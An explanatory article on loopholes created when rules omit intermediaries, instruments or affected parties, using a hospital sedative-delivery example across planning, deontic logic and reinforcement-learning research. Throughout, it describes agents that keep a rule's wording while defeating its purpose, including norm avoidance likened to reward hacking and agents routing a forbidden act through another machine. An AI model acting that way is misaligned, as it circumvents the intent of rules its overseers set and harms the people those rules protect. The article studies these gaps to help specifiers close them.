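# Loopholes through unlisted intermediaries in formal rules, and how to check a specification for missing parties

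## What is a loophole through an unlisted party?

A loophole through an unlisted party is a gap in a written rule that forbids somebody to do something. A person, machine or tool that the rule does not mention can make the forbidden thing happen without anybody breaking the rule. Lawyers meet such gaps when a company under trade restrictions does its business through a subsidiary. Computer scientists meet them when a planning program, which searches for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, finds a sequence that its designer forgot to forbid. In both fields the rules belong to a specification, which is a written set of rules precise enough that a machine or an official can use it to decide whether an act complies.

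Suppose a hospital ward's specification contains one rule about sedatives: "the nursing robot must not hand the sedative to the patient". The managers wrote it so that patients would get the drug only from a human nurse. The ward also has a delivery robot, which carries whatever is in its tray to the bed named on the label. No rule mentions the delivery robot or the patient in the next bed.

The nursing robot can follow the rule exactly while the sedative still reaches the patient, because other machines on the ward also move things. The patient in the next bed is worse off, because the rule protects only one patient. The nursing robot could hand the drug directly to the neighbour without breaking the rule.

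The addressee is the actor whom a rule binds, here the nursing robot. A principal is an actor who sets another agent or a tool to work. The principal may work through an intermediary, which is another agent, or an instrument, which is a tool or process that is not an agent. An affected party is someone who bears the consequences of an act, whether or not a rule mentions them. The delivery robot counts as an agent, though a simple one, because it reads a label and finds its own way to the bed.

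### The parts of a rule

A prohibition has an addressee, a forbidden act, an object (the thing handled and the recipient), a condition under which it applies, and exceptions. Writers often leave the condition and the exceptions blank, as the ward's managers did. They can define each part with a list of names or a description.

| Slot | In the ward rule | Filled by a list | Filled by a description |
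|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | the nursing robot | "nursing robots A and B" | "any machine that moves medicines" |
| Forbidden act | hand over | "hand, pour or inject" | "cause to receive" |
| Object | the sedative; the patient | "midazolam; the patient in bed 4" | "any sedative; anyone in a bed" |
| Condition | none | "on Saturdays and Sundays" | "while no human nurse is present" |
| Exceptions | none | "unless Dr Osei orders it" | "unless a doctor orders it" |

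A list-based rule identifies its subjects by name, while a role-based rule identifies them by a defined function, such as "provider" or "covered entity". Designers of multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots act in a shared environment, allow for both. They usually call such rules norms, and *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language* (2021) defines the addressee of a norm as the agents or roles responsible for fulfilling it.

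Lists are easy to apply, but they go out of date. When the ward buys another robot, the list does not cover it until somebody adds it. A description can cover newcomers without being edited, but somebody has to judge whether each one fits, and the description itself may be too narrow. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, examined Isaac Asimov's rules for his fictional robots and found this weakness in the phrase "human being". A designer could give a robot a description of humans based on skin colour, height or accent, and everyone outside that description would lose the protection of the laws without any change to their wording. It is not always obvious whether a rule uses a name or a description. "The nursing robot" sounds like a role, but on a ward with only one such machine it works as a name.

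Formal models of norms do not always have all these slots. Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, write a norm as

n = ⟨d_o, a_con, a_sub, dl, c⟩

where d_o marks the norm as an obligation or a prohibition, a_con is the action that activates it, a_sub is the action that it targets, dl is a deadline and c is the penalty for breaking it. In their worked scenario a software agent plans the response to an earthquake, and one of its norms is ⟨f, detectShock, buildShelter, 3, 5⟩: for 3 units of time after detecting shocks, do not build a shelter, at a penalty of 5. The tuple has no slot for the addressee, because the model plans for a single agent and every norm binds that agent. Other agents enter only as a source of changes in the world or of messages. The tuple has no slot for an affected party either. The people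 who might be standing under a half-built shelter when the next shock comes are nowhere in the norm.

The slot for the forbidden act can also hold something other than an act. Alechina, Dastani and Logan, in their survey for the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), distinguish norms on actions from norms on states and norms on patterns of behaviour over time. The ward rule concerns an action by one machine, whereas a norm on a state would concern the patient having the sedative, however it got there.

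### Why silence gives leave to act

Leaving a party out of the rules can do harm under default permission, because agents may do whatever no rule forbids. Shams and colleagues adopt this convention for their model: "Everything is permitted unless it is explicitly prohibited." Under default prohibition, an agent may do only what some rule allows, so the omission would do little harm.

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, has a close relative of this convention in its basic definitions. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, give the standard ones. Let Op mean that p is obligatory. Then

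- p is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory: Fp = O¬p
- p is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory: Pp = ¬O¬p

An act is permitted when there is no obligation to refrain from it. So in any complete description of a situation, every act is either forbidden or permitted, including acts that nobody considered.

Under these definitions, a set of rules may leave a question open, meaning that neither O¬p nor ¬O¬p follows from it. Default permission closes the question by treating p as permitted whenever no prohibition of p follows from the rules. Let p be "the delivery robot carries the sedative to the patient". O¬p does not follow from the ward's specification, so Pp holds by default. The same reasoning permits the nursing robot to hand the drug to the patient in the next bed. The managers decided neither of these things, yet on paper both permissions look exactly like one they had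 considered and granted. Pigozzi and van der Torre list the treatment of different kinds of permission among fifteen challenges for the field.

Default permission is practical because nobody can write down every harmless thing a robot may do. Under default prohibition, the delivery robot could not bring breakfast until somebody had written a rule allowing it, and a careless rule, such as "the delivery robot may carry trays to beds", would let the sedative through again. But default permission creates an imbalance between the agent and whoever writes its rules. Shams and colleagues assume that their agent knows every action available to it. The person writing a prohibition may have thought of only a few of those actions, and the agent is permitted to do the rest.

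### Missing actors, missing instruments, missing affected parties

In the ward example, the missing party is the delivery robot. It can cause the outcome the rule is meant to prevent, but no rule applies to it. In principle, the managers could write one that does, because the robot can follow instructions.

If the intermediary is a conveyor belt, adding it to the list of addressees achieves nothing, because a belt cannot comply with a rule or break one. A belt is an instrument, so any rule about it has to bind whoever loads it or switches it on. A natural force such as gravity can also be an instrument. Clarke recounts an Asimov story in which officials obtain robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to injure a human but does not require them to prevent harm. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing that it was fast and strong enough to catch the weight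 in time, so letting go would not count as injuring anyone. Once the weight was falling, the robot would be free to let it hit the person.

When a rule omits an affected party rather than an intermediary, the addressee can do the harmful act directly and openly. The nursing robot can itself give the sedative to the patient in the next bed. Clarke finds the same omission in Asimov's laws, which consider only humans and give no recognition to animals, plants or undiscovered intelligent life. Under those laws, a robot may clear a forest of everything that lives in it, as long as no human is harmed and no human has ordered otherwise.

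Each of these omissions makes a rule under-inclusive, meaning that it misses cases its purpose covers. The omissions can also occur together, as when someone writes the wrong bed number on a label and the delivery robot takes the sedative to the neighbour. The rule binds only the nursing robot and protects only the original patient, so it would have to add both the delivery robot and the neighbour to cover this case. To check whether a specification is complete, its author has to consider every stakeholder, meaning everyone who acts under it and everyone it affects.

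### Avoidance, violation, ambiguity and conflict

Avoidance, unlike violation, reaches the outcome a rule was meant to prevent without breaking the rule's wording. In the earthquake scenario of Shams and colleagues, a survivors' camp, which needs a shelter, is worth 18 to the agent. If the agent builds the shelter too soon after the shocks, it violates the norm, incurs a penalty of 5 and scores 13. If it waits, it complies and scores 18. Suppose we add to their scenario a neighbouring crew that no norm covers. If the agent gets the crew to build the shelter at once, it also scores 18. A planner that counts only goals and penalties would rate this plan equal to waiting, even though it defeats the point of the norm.

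Stricter enforcement does not close this loophole. According to the survey in the Journal of Applied Logics, designers enforce norms either by regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, or by sanctions afterward, which work only if someone can observe the violation. The ward could regiment its rule by locking the nursing robot's gripper whenever the patient reaches for the sedative, or it could log every breach and take the robot out of service. Neither measure would stop the drug from arriving on the delivery robot's tray, because that delivery does not violate the rule.

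An agent can also avoid a norm without involving another party. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on agents that learn by trial and error under norms, Alcaraz (2026) treats norm avoidance as keeping to a norm while circumventing its purpose, for example by triggering one of the norm's own exceptions. Alcaraz likens this to reward hacking, in which a learning agent collects its reward in a way its designer did not intend. If the ward rule had an exception for emergencies, a nursing robot could avoid the rule without help from the delivery robot by setting off the emergency alarm and then handing over the sedative.

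The thesis also tests for avoidance under different circumstances. Either the agent or an outside source may disable the norm, and a fully compliant path to the goal may or may not exist. Sometimes the agent has an innocent reason for entering the disabling state, because another of its goals takes it there anyway. These differences affect blame, but "avoidance" describes what happened to the rule, whether or not anybody intended it. If a pharmacist loads the tray by mistake, the nursing robot is not to blame, but the patient still gets the sedative.

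Ambiguous wording is a separate defect. In Clarke's example, a robot far stronger than any human is ordered to pull a bar "firmly", and it bends the bar and ruins the control mechanism behind it. Careful readers could disagree over whether the robot followed the order. In a pure case of avoidance, they would agree that the addressee followed the wording, and would regret that it did.

Whether a rule has this kind of loophole can depend on who applies it. A supervisor might argue that a nursing robot that puts a sedative on a tray labelled for the patient has handed it over in stages. On that reading, loading the tray is a violation, and the loophole closes without a change to the text. A program can apply that reading only if the specification already defines handing over to include loading the tray.

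Conflict is different again, since it leaves the addressee with no way to comply, whereas an agent that avoids a rule has a compliant course of action and takes it. Suppose the ward adopts another rule, "the nursing robot must hand each patient every drug on the chart", and the sedative is on the chart. Whatever the nursing robot does, it breaks a rule. Standard deontic logic excludes this situation by an axiom, ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), which states that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, but real rulebooks can contain such conflicts. In the Asimov story that introduced the laws, as Clarke describes it, a robot has a weak order to approach a source of danger and a strong tendency to protect itself, and it circles the danger at the distance where the two balance.

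### A divided murder in *The Naked Sun*

Isaac Asimov's novel *The Naked Sun* (1957) contains an early fictional example of a divided act. The First Law of Asimov's robots begins "A robot may not injure a human being", but the detective Elijah Baley argues that this wording leaves out a qualification. He restates the law as "A robot may do nothing that, to its knowledge ...". A robot could therefore put poison in someone's food if it did not know that the substance was poison. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Baley builds on this to describe how two robots could together carry out a murder by following separate instructions, each of them innocent.

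Clarke takes the First Law to prevent anyone from using a robot as a tool or accomplice in murder. If Baley is right, it does so only when the robot knows what it is taking part in. This flaw differs slightly from the one on the ward, because the description "a robot" covers both machines and leaves neither out of the rule. The law fails to prevent the murder because it applies to each robot's knowledge separately, and neither robot knows enough to be in breach. The person who divided the task knows the whole plan, but the Three Laws bind only robots.

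## How does a planner get round a rule that names one actor?

A planning program works from a model of the world that its designer has written. In classical planning, the simplest kind, the model has four parts, which *Solving Multiagent Planning Problems with Concurrent Conditional Effects* (2019) sets out as

Π = ⟨F, A, I, G⟩

F is a set of fluents (facts that can change), A is a set of actions, I is the initial state and G is the goal. A state makes every fluent either true or false. Each action has a precondition, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which are the changes it makes. Some effects are conditional and occur only if something else is true at the time. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from I, where each action's precondition holds when that action occurs. It solves the problem if everything in G is true at the end.

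The program finds a plan by searching. It works out which actions are possible in the initial state, computes the state each would produce, and repeats this from those states until it reaches the goal. If each action has a numerical weight, the program can look for the plan with the lowest total.

Suppose one such program schedules everyone on the hospital ward, including the human nurse. A doctor has prescribed the sedative, so the goal is "the patient has the sedative". The sedative starts in the cupboard. The costs below are invented, and the highest is for the nurse's time.

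| Action | Precondition | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing robot fetches | sedative in cupboard | nursing robot holds it | 1 |
| Nursing robot hands over | nursing robot holds it | patient has it | 1 |
| Nursing robot loads tray | nursing robot holds it | sedative on tray | 1 |
| Nursing robot writes label | none | label names the patient's bed | 1 |
| Delivery robot runs | sedative on tray | if the label names the patient's bed, patient has it | 1 |
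| Nursing robot pages nurse | none | nurse at bedside | 1 |
| Nurse gives | nursing robot holds it, nurse at bedside | patient has it | 5 |

Without any rule, the lowest-cost plan is for the nursing robot to fetch the sedative and hand it over, at a cost of 2. Sending it on the tray costs 4. The managers want the nursing robot to fetch the sedative, page the nurse and let the nurse give it, which costs 7.

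### Deleting the hand-over

The most direct way to model the managers' rule is to delete the second row of the table. The program then searches the remaining six actions and finds this plan.

| Step | Action | Where the sedative is afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nursing robot fetches | in the nursing robot's gripper |
| 2 | Nursing robot loads tray | on the tray |
| 3 | Nursing robot writes label | on the tray, addressed to the patient |
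| 4 | Delivery robot runs | with the patient |

The program is not evading the rule in this search, because it has no record of the rule or its purpose. The hand-over is absent from its model. The tray plan was already available at a cost of 4, and it became the lowest-cost plan when the managers deleted the hand-over. The actors' names don't affect the search either, since they are only parts of the actions' labels. The program would find the same plan if the labels were a1 to a7.

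Some planning systems leave the actions in place and check each finished plan against the rules. *Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance* (Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues, 2023) describes one for a company that moves a user's personal data between servers to produce job recommendations. The planner chooses between two datasets, two ways of processing them, two intermediary servers on the way out and two on the way back, which makes 16 possible plans. A legal checker then examines each plan action by action under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and accepts it only if every action is legal. *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues) describes a later version of the system that keeps this test.

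Checking each action in a plan can catch a route through an intermediary if the rule also covers the intermediary's actions. The GDPR checker applies the same test to every transfer, whichever server sends the data, so one transfer to a country that fails the law's conditions rules out the whole plan. On the ward, a similar checker would pass all four steps of the tray plan, because the only rule concerns the hand-over.

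### Charging for the hand-over

The managers could instead leave the hand-over in the model and add a penalty, c, to its cost. The direct plan then costs 2 + c, while the tray plan still costs 4 and the nurse plan 7. The nursing robot still hands over the sedative if c is below 2, and puts it on the tray if c is above 2. No value of c makes the program choose the nurse plan, because the tray plan always costs less.

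Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, compared banning a move with penalising it in a simulated warehouse. Their robot patrols the edge of a room divided into cells and should avoid entering a cell where a person is standing. It plans with A*, a standard search method that always extends the path with the lowest estimated total cost. They banned the move by changing the line of the program that decides whether a move is legal, and penalised it by changing the line that computes the cost.

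In Jones and Wray's simplest example, going round a person costs 4 and going through costs 2 plus the penalty, so the robot goes through at a penalty of 1 and round at a penalty of 3. In a scenario with a longer detour, it went round only if the penalty was above 8. Under the ban, it went round however long the detour was, unless the detour took more moves than the patrol allowed. In that case it did not move at all, whereas a robot with a penalty of 9 passed through a person's cell and finished the patrol. Jones and Wray then let the robot under the ban allow itself to disturb one more person when a search failed.

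Both versions of the norm apply only to the robot's own moves. Jones and Wray mention that if crates blocked half the room, somebody might call a forklift to move them. If the robot's model included that call as an action, neither the ban nor the penalty would protect people in the forklift's way.

### Forbidding the state instead

The managers could also forbid a state instead of restricting actions. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies rules of this form, in which a formula φ must be false throughout the plan.

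Suppose φ is "the patient has the sedative". The rule then blocks the hand-over and the last step of the tray plan. But it also blocks the nurse, because the patient ends up with the sedative whoever brings it. The program therefore has no plan left. The managers wanted to stop only robots from supplying the drug, so this version of the rule is over-inclusive.

The managers might narrow φ to "the patient has the sedative and no nurse is at the bedside". The lowest-cost plan then fetches the drug, pages the nurse and has the nursing robot hand the drug over, at a cost of 3. If the managers also delete the hand-over, the program pages the nurse and sends the drug on the tray, at a cost of 5. In both plans the nurse stands by the bed while a robot supplies the sedative.

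The managers care about how the patient got the drug, which the fluents in the table do not record. They need a new fluent, "a nurse gave it", which only the nurse's action makes true. If φ is "the patient has the sedative and no nurse gave it", the only plan left is the one that costs 7. The new fluent also has to refer to a particular dose. Otherwise, once a nurse had given the patient Monday's dose, the program could send Tuesday's dose on the tray.

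A penalty also works better on a state than on an action. If the managers add a penalty of c whenever the patient has a sedative that no nurse gave, the direct plan totals 2 + c and the tray plan 4 + c, so the program chooses the nurse when c is above 5.

If the ward later buys a drone that can fly medicines to a bed, φ covers drone deliveries too, as long as the model lists "the patient has the sedative" among their effects. A designer could get the same result by adding a precondition to every action that might supply the drug, but would have to find all of those actions, including any added later.

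The rule depends on that list of effects being complete. If the model includes only the tray reaching the bed as the effect of the delivery robot's run, φ stays false in the model even when the real patient picks up the sedative. The program would not then use the tray to supply the patient, but it might still put the drug on the tray for another reason, such as freeing the nursing robot's gripper. φ also protects only the patient it mentions, not the one in the next bed.

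Banning a state makes the search harder, because a plan can be doomed before φ becomes true. If the delivery robot sets off by itself whenever its tray is loaded and labelled, loading a labelled tray is already a mistake. Steinmetz and colleagues developed ways for a planner to learn during its search which states make φ unavoidable. In a large experiment, these techniques often did better than rewriting the problem to build φ into it, and better than discarding only the states in which φ was true.

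### Weld and Etzioni's protected conditions

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, had already proposed that planners should protect conditions in the world. In one of their examples, an owner tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody has backed up. Weld and Etzioni let the owner state what must not be lost, because a list of forbidden commands would have to anticipate every way of losing a file.

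Their main constraint is *dont-disturb*(C). A sequence of n actions satisfies it if

W₀ ⊨ Cθ implies Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ, for every j from 1 to n and every θ

W₀ describes the world at the start and Wⱼ describes it after the jth action. The symbol ⊨ means that the description makes the sentence true, and θ replaces the variables in C with particular things, such as the name of a file. Any instance of C that is true at the start must therefore stay true after every action.

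The agent does not have to repair instances of C that were already false. If an owner wants a set of files kept private and one of them is readable at the start, the agent may leave it readable. One benefit is that *dont-disturb* constraints can never conflict with each other, since an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

A weaker constraint, *restore*(C), lets the agent make C false as long as C is true again at the end. An agent might decompress a file to read it and compress it again afterwards. *Dont-disturb* has the highest priority, followed by the agent's goal and then *restore*.

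Before adding an action, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each protected condition. If it finds a threat, it can respond in four ways. Suppose the ward protects "the patient does not have the sedative, or a nurse gave it", and the planner considers adding the delivery robot's run.

The planner can *disavow* the threat if the harmful effect was already true at the start, but the patient began without the sedative. It can *confront* the threat by preventing a conditional effect, here by keeping the patient's bed off the label, but then the tray is useless for reaching the goal. It can *evade* the threat by making the other half of the condition true, which means getting a nurse to give the drug. Or it can *refuse* the action and look for another way. On the ward, the only plan that reaches the goal and satisfies the constraint is to have the nurse give the drug. The comparison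 is fast, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the constraint.

### Effects that other agents produce

The definition of *dont-disturb* applies to every action in the sequence, whoever performs it. It therefore covers the delivery robot if the robot's run is a step in the plan, which is the case when one program schedules the whole ward.

Suppose instead that the nursing robot has its own planner, and the delivery robot makes a round at noon without being told. The nursing robot's plan is only to fetch the sedative, load the tray and label it. The protected condition holds after each of these three actions, so the plan satisfies the constraint. The delivery robot then takes the tray on its round, and the patient has the sedative a few minutes after noon.

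Weld and Etzioni assume that their agent is the only cause of change in the world, and the noon round breaks that assumption. *Planning for Contingencies* lists this assumption among the "perfect knowledge assumptions" of classical planners and gives the example that nobody else will use the car and empty its tank.

A planner that works under this assumption is unlikely to exploit the delivery robot on purpose. If its model includes what happens at noon, for example as a delayed effect of loading the tray, the constraint rules out the plan. If the model leaves noon out, the planner cannot predict that loading the tray will get the drug to the patient, so the delivery is an accident. The danger arises when the model includes the useful effect but omits the forbidden one. For instance, a designer might record that a labelled tray leads to a sleeping patient without recording that the patient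 took a sedative.

Accidents of this sort can happen even when every agent plans carefully. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) considers agents whose models contain everything they need for their own tasks but nothing about the joint effects of their actions. Harmful side effects appear only when the agents carry out their plans at the same time. The paper proposes a separate process that monitors the agents and penalises them when their actions produce such effects. Four years earlier, the survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) found that existing work had studied only the side effects of a single agent's actions.

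A planning model can also include other agents as parties harmed by a plan. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines harmful side effects by what a plan does to the agency of other agents in the same environment. For example, a truck that spills oil along its route may leave animals unable to cross the ground behind it. A planner built on this definition would take account of the neighbour in the next bed if the sedative left them unable to do something. The definition covers agents affected by a plan, but it does not address an agent that uses another agent as its means.

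Weld and Etzioni suggest adding an argument to each constraint that states whose actions it covers. With *self*, the agent watches only its own actions. With *Sam*, it also tries to stop Sam from violating the constraint, and with *everyone* it tries to stop everybody. They see several problems with having the agent police other people. The agent does not know what others are trying to achieve, so it might tidy up while somebody is still working. They expect users to find such vigilance extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also neglect useful work to keep checking for danger.

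The ward's managers need the nursing robot to be responsible for what it causes, directly or through others. The argument *self* is too narrow for this, and *everyone* is too broad because it would make the robot police the whole building. The proposal has no argument that fits, although some logics of action can express that one agent brings something about through another.

### Judging the whole plan

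*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) allows for changes that the planner does not cause. Its model separates the agent's actions from exogenous actions, which happen at fixed times if their preconditions hold. Each fact and each of the agent's actions gets a number, negative if morally bad and positive if good. The paper also defines six ethical principles for judging a plan as a whole.

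The principles are tested on two well-known thought experiments in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In the other, the bystander can stop the trolley by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. The trolley's movement is an exogenous action in both models.

| Principle | The plan is permissible if | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man | Difficulty of checking |
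|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | no action in it is bad in itself | yes | no | polynomial time |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state is better than its final state | yes | yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | omitting some of its actions would not have prevented any harm in the final state | no | no | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | no other plan would have prevented any harm in the final state | no | no | PSPACE-complete |
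| Do no instrumental harm | no harm in the final state is a means to the goal | yes | no | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the deontological and instrumental tests, aims at something good and nothing bad, and does more good than harm overall | yes | no | co-NP-complete |

The last column shows how the work of checking each principle grows with the size of the problem. Checking the deontological principle is quick, because the program reads through the plan once. Checking either of the two principles labelled PSPACE-complete is as hard as finding a plan, and requires a search through everything the agent could have done instead.

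Checking a plan against the co-NP-complete principles requires a search through subsets of its actions, and a plan of 20 actions has more than a million subsets. A plan fails the do-no-harm test if leaving out some set of its actions would have prevented the harm, but nobody knows a fast way to find such a set. Lindner and colleagues show why removing one action at a time is not enough, using the example of a room lit by both a lamp and a candle. The room stays bright if either is removed, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither lights it.

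In this model of the ward, the delivery robot's noon round is one exogenous action. The drug's effect is another, and it makes the patient fall asleep if the patient has the sedative. The goal is for the patient to be asleep, which is worth +2. No nurse is on duty, so the patient having the sedative counts as a harm, worth −1. Every other fact and every action is worth 0. The nursing robot's plan is to fetch the drug, load the tray and label it.

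The deontological principle permits this plan because none of the three actions is bad in itself, and a checker of individual actions would pass it for the same reason. The do-no-harm principle rejects it because the patient would not have the sedative if the nursing robot had not loaded the tray. It doesn't matter that another machine carried it the last few metres. This principle is much closer to what the managers wanted than a rule about handing over. But if a pharmacist would have loaded another dose anyway, omitting the nursing robot's actions would not change the final state, so the principle permits the plan.

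The two principles that deal with harm as a means give a more surprising result. By definition, a harm is a means to the goal if the goal would not come about once the harmful effect is deleted from some of the actions in the plan. This test works as expected when the nursing robot itself hands over the drug. If handing it over no longer gives the patient the sedative, the patient stays awake, so the harm is a means and the plan fails.

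In the tray plan, however, none of the nursing robot's actions has the harmful effect, which belongs instead to the delivery robot's run, an exogenous action outside the plan. The plan has no harmful effect to delete, so the patient still falls asleep and the sedative does not count as a means. Read literally, the instrumental-harm principle forbids the nursing robot from giving the drug but permits it to send the drug by tray. The double-effect principle also permits the tray plan, which aims at something good and has a total value of +1.

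This looks like an oversight in the definition rather than a flaw in the idea. Deleting the harmful effect from exogenous actions too would make the tray plan fail, but it would not change the verdict on pulling the lever, because the five people survive whether or not the trolley kills the man on the side track. The example still shows that a principle written to judge whole plans can have the same gap as the ward rule if part of its definition covers only the agent's own actions.

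The do-no-harm principle and *dont-disturb* also treat time differently. Lindner and colleagues consider harm only in the final state, so a plan may hurt somebody and heal them later, which *dont-disturb* does not allow. For designers who want temporary harm to count, Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact that becomes true when harm occurs and stays true from then on.

### Learning agents that trigger an exception

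The programs described so far search a model that somebody wrote. A reinforcement learning agent starts without a model and learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Alcaraz studies how such agents avoid norms, a problem that *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) had also described.

One example is a "vegan" version of Pac-Man. The agent must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost beside it to protect itself. Eating a ghost earns extra reward, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. It then stands next to them and eats them without breaking the rule.

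Alcaraz calls a norm *defeated* when an exception applies to it. Doing what the norm forbids is a violation only if the norm has not been defeated. If it has, the act is merely non-compliant, and it counts as avoidance unless the agent has an excuse. One excuse is that something outside the agent's control defeated the norm and no compliant route to the goal remained. The other is that the agent defeated the norm while compliantly pursuing another goal, and had no compliant route that would have left the norm in force. Taken literally, the formal definition requires both excuses, but either is enough in the accompanying explanation and the test cases.

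The definition therefore needs a way to identify who defeated the norm. An agent is responsible if another action available to it would have made that defeat less likely, regardless of what the agent intended.

The dissertation tests three methods. Each ranks its objectives and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it. *Lex* first minimises violations, then minimises non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and then seeks reward. *Lex-C* adds two objectives just above reward: reaching the agent's goals and, below that, complying with norms no matter who defeated them. *Lex-O* uses the same order as Lex-C but accepts another goal as an excuse.

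| Case | Situation | Desired behaviour | Methods that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An obstacle blocks a self-driving car's only route | drive on the pavement | all three |
| 2 | An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a longer route | take the longer route | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| 3 | An agent can take too little energy from a shared pool to gain the right to buy from the national grid | do not create the exception | all three |
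| 4 | The agent takes too little because it is sharing with neighbours | share, then buy | Lex-O |
| 5 | A tram may speed only when late, and could make itself late | leave on time | all three |
| 6 | A tram waits at a busy stop to pick up more passengers | wait, then save time at the next stop without speeding | all three |

An agent that seeks only reward behaves as desired only in case 1. These results show that the methods do what they were designed to do, but they provide little evidence of how well the methods would work elsewhere. Each case is a small, fully predictable environment built to represent one combination of circumstances, and the dissertation's own criteria determine the desired behaviour. Alcaraz acknowledges that readers may disagree about case 4, in which Lex-C shares the energy but does not go on to buy any. Lex-C and Lex-O also need someone to tell them which states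 count as goals, whereas Lex does not.

The car, the tram and the energy buyer all do the restricted thing themselves after an exception has come into force, rather than using another actor to escape the norm. The nursing robot that loads a tray triggers no exception, so the rule about handing over is never defeated, and the robot complies with it throughout. It would record no violation or non-compliance. Under all three methods, the robot could therefore use the tray, and would do so if that earned more reward than paging the nurse.

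The test of responsibility carries over more easily than the methods do. A designer could ask whether another action would have made it less likely that the patient received the sedative from a robot, rather than whether it would have made the norm's defeat less likely. Loading the tray fails that test, whichever machine then gives the sedative. The designer would still have to tell the agent which outcome to track, because the ward rule does not mention one.

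Alcaraz leaves cooperation between agents to future work, but imagines two or more agents defeating each other's norms so that each escapes its own restrictions. On the ward, a delivery robot might sound the emergency alarm so that the nursing robot could use its emergency exception. The nursing robot would then do the forbidden act itself, but by the dissertation's test it would be responsible for defeating the rule only if it could have made the alarm less likely.

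## Can a logic of action say that one agent acts through another?

Weld and Etzioni's constraints could cover an agent's own actions or everybody's, but not the things an agent gets others to do. To write a rule about those, a specifier needs a language that can express one agent acting through another. Logics of agency are the obvious candidates. They represent only which agent produced which result, not what the agent physically did. They differ on whether one agent can produce another agent's act, and some of the best-known systems rule it out.

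*A STIT Logic Analysis of Social Influence* (Lorini and Sartor, 2014) uses an example in which an apple, a banana and a pear lie on a table and two agents eat one each. Call the agents Ana and Ben, and suppose also that their host needs the banana for a cake and has only one rule, "Ana must not eat the banana". Like the nursing robot that loads a tray, Ana can defeat the rule's purpose without breaking it if she gets Ben to eat the banana.

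### The "brings it about" operator

In the older family of these logics, E_a A means that agent a brings it about that A. Carmo's *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency* (2007) traces the operator to Stig Kanger, Ingmar Pörn and Lars Lindahl. If a is Ana and A is "the banana is gone", Ana can bring it about that the banana is gone (E_a A) or that it is not gone (E_a ¬A), or she can do neither and remain passive.

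Porello and Troquard (2015), in *Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic*, list four principles as the usual core of these logics:

- Success: E_a A → A. If Ana brings it about that the banana is gone, then it is gone.
- Avoidability: ¬E_a ⊤, where ⊤ is any logical truth. Nobody brings it about that the banana is either gone or not gone.
- Combination: (E_a A ∧ E_a B) → E_a(A ∧ B). If Ana brings about two things, she brings about both together.
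- Equivalence: if A and B are logically equivalent, then so are E_a A and E_a B.

Only the avoidability principle has been controversial, and Porello and Troquard find essentially one opponent, the logician Brian Chellas.

None of the four allows the inference that an agent who brings about a result also brings about its logical consequences. Someone who sets out to become rich and succeeds has made it true that they are rich or unhealthy, but Porello and Troquard deny that the person did that purposefully.

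Sergot (2008), in *The logic of unwitting collective agency*, applies the operator to humans, robots and mechanical devices that follow fixed rules, and includes results that the agent neither intended nor noticed. Porello and Troquard go further and treat tools as agents. For example, a screwdriver brings it about that a loose screw and a turning force become a tight screw. In this family of logics, a specifier can write the same kind of formula about an instrument as about an intermediary.

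### Making somebody else do it

Since E_b A is a statement, the operator can apply to it again. E_a E_b A means that Ana brings it about that Ben brings it about that the banana is gone. Carmo reads it as "a made b do". E_a ¬E_b A means that Ana made Ben avoid doing it.

Adding operators for obligation and prohibition turns these statements into rules. Carmo suggests writing a prohibition on a as FE_a A, short for O¬E_a A. He uses the combined operators to show that a hospital regulation denying patients access to their own records is ambiguous. It might mean only that a doctor may read a patient's record and the patient may not, or it might also oblige the doctor to bring it about that the patient does not read it.

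The host's rule becomes FE_a A. It does not forbid E_a E_b A, because E_a E_b A does not imply E_a A. The success principle lets us derive E_b A from E_a E_b A, and then A from E_b A, but nothing in the list lets us derive E_a A. A small model with three possible situations and one more person, Cara, shows that no proof of any length could derive it.

| Situation | Banana gone (A) | Ben brings it about (E_b A) | Ana makes Ben do it (E_a E_b A) | Ana brings it about (E_a A) |
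|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana hands Ben the banana and he eats it | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cara eats the banana | yes | no | no | no |
| Nobody eats the banana | no | no | no | no |

This model satisfies all four principles if Ana and Ben bring about nothing else. In the first situation, Ana makes Ben eat the banana and still keeps the host's rule.

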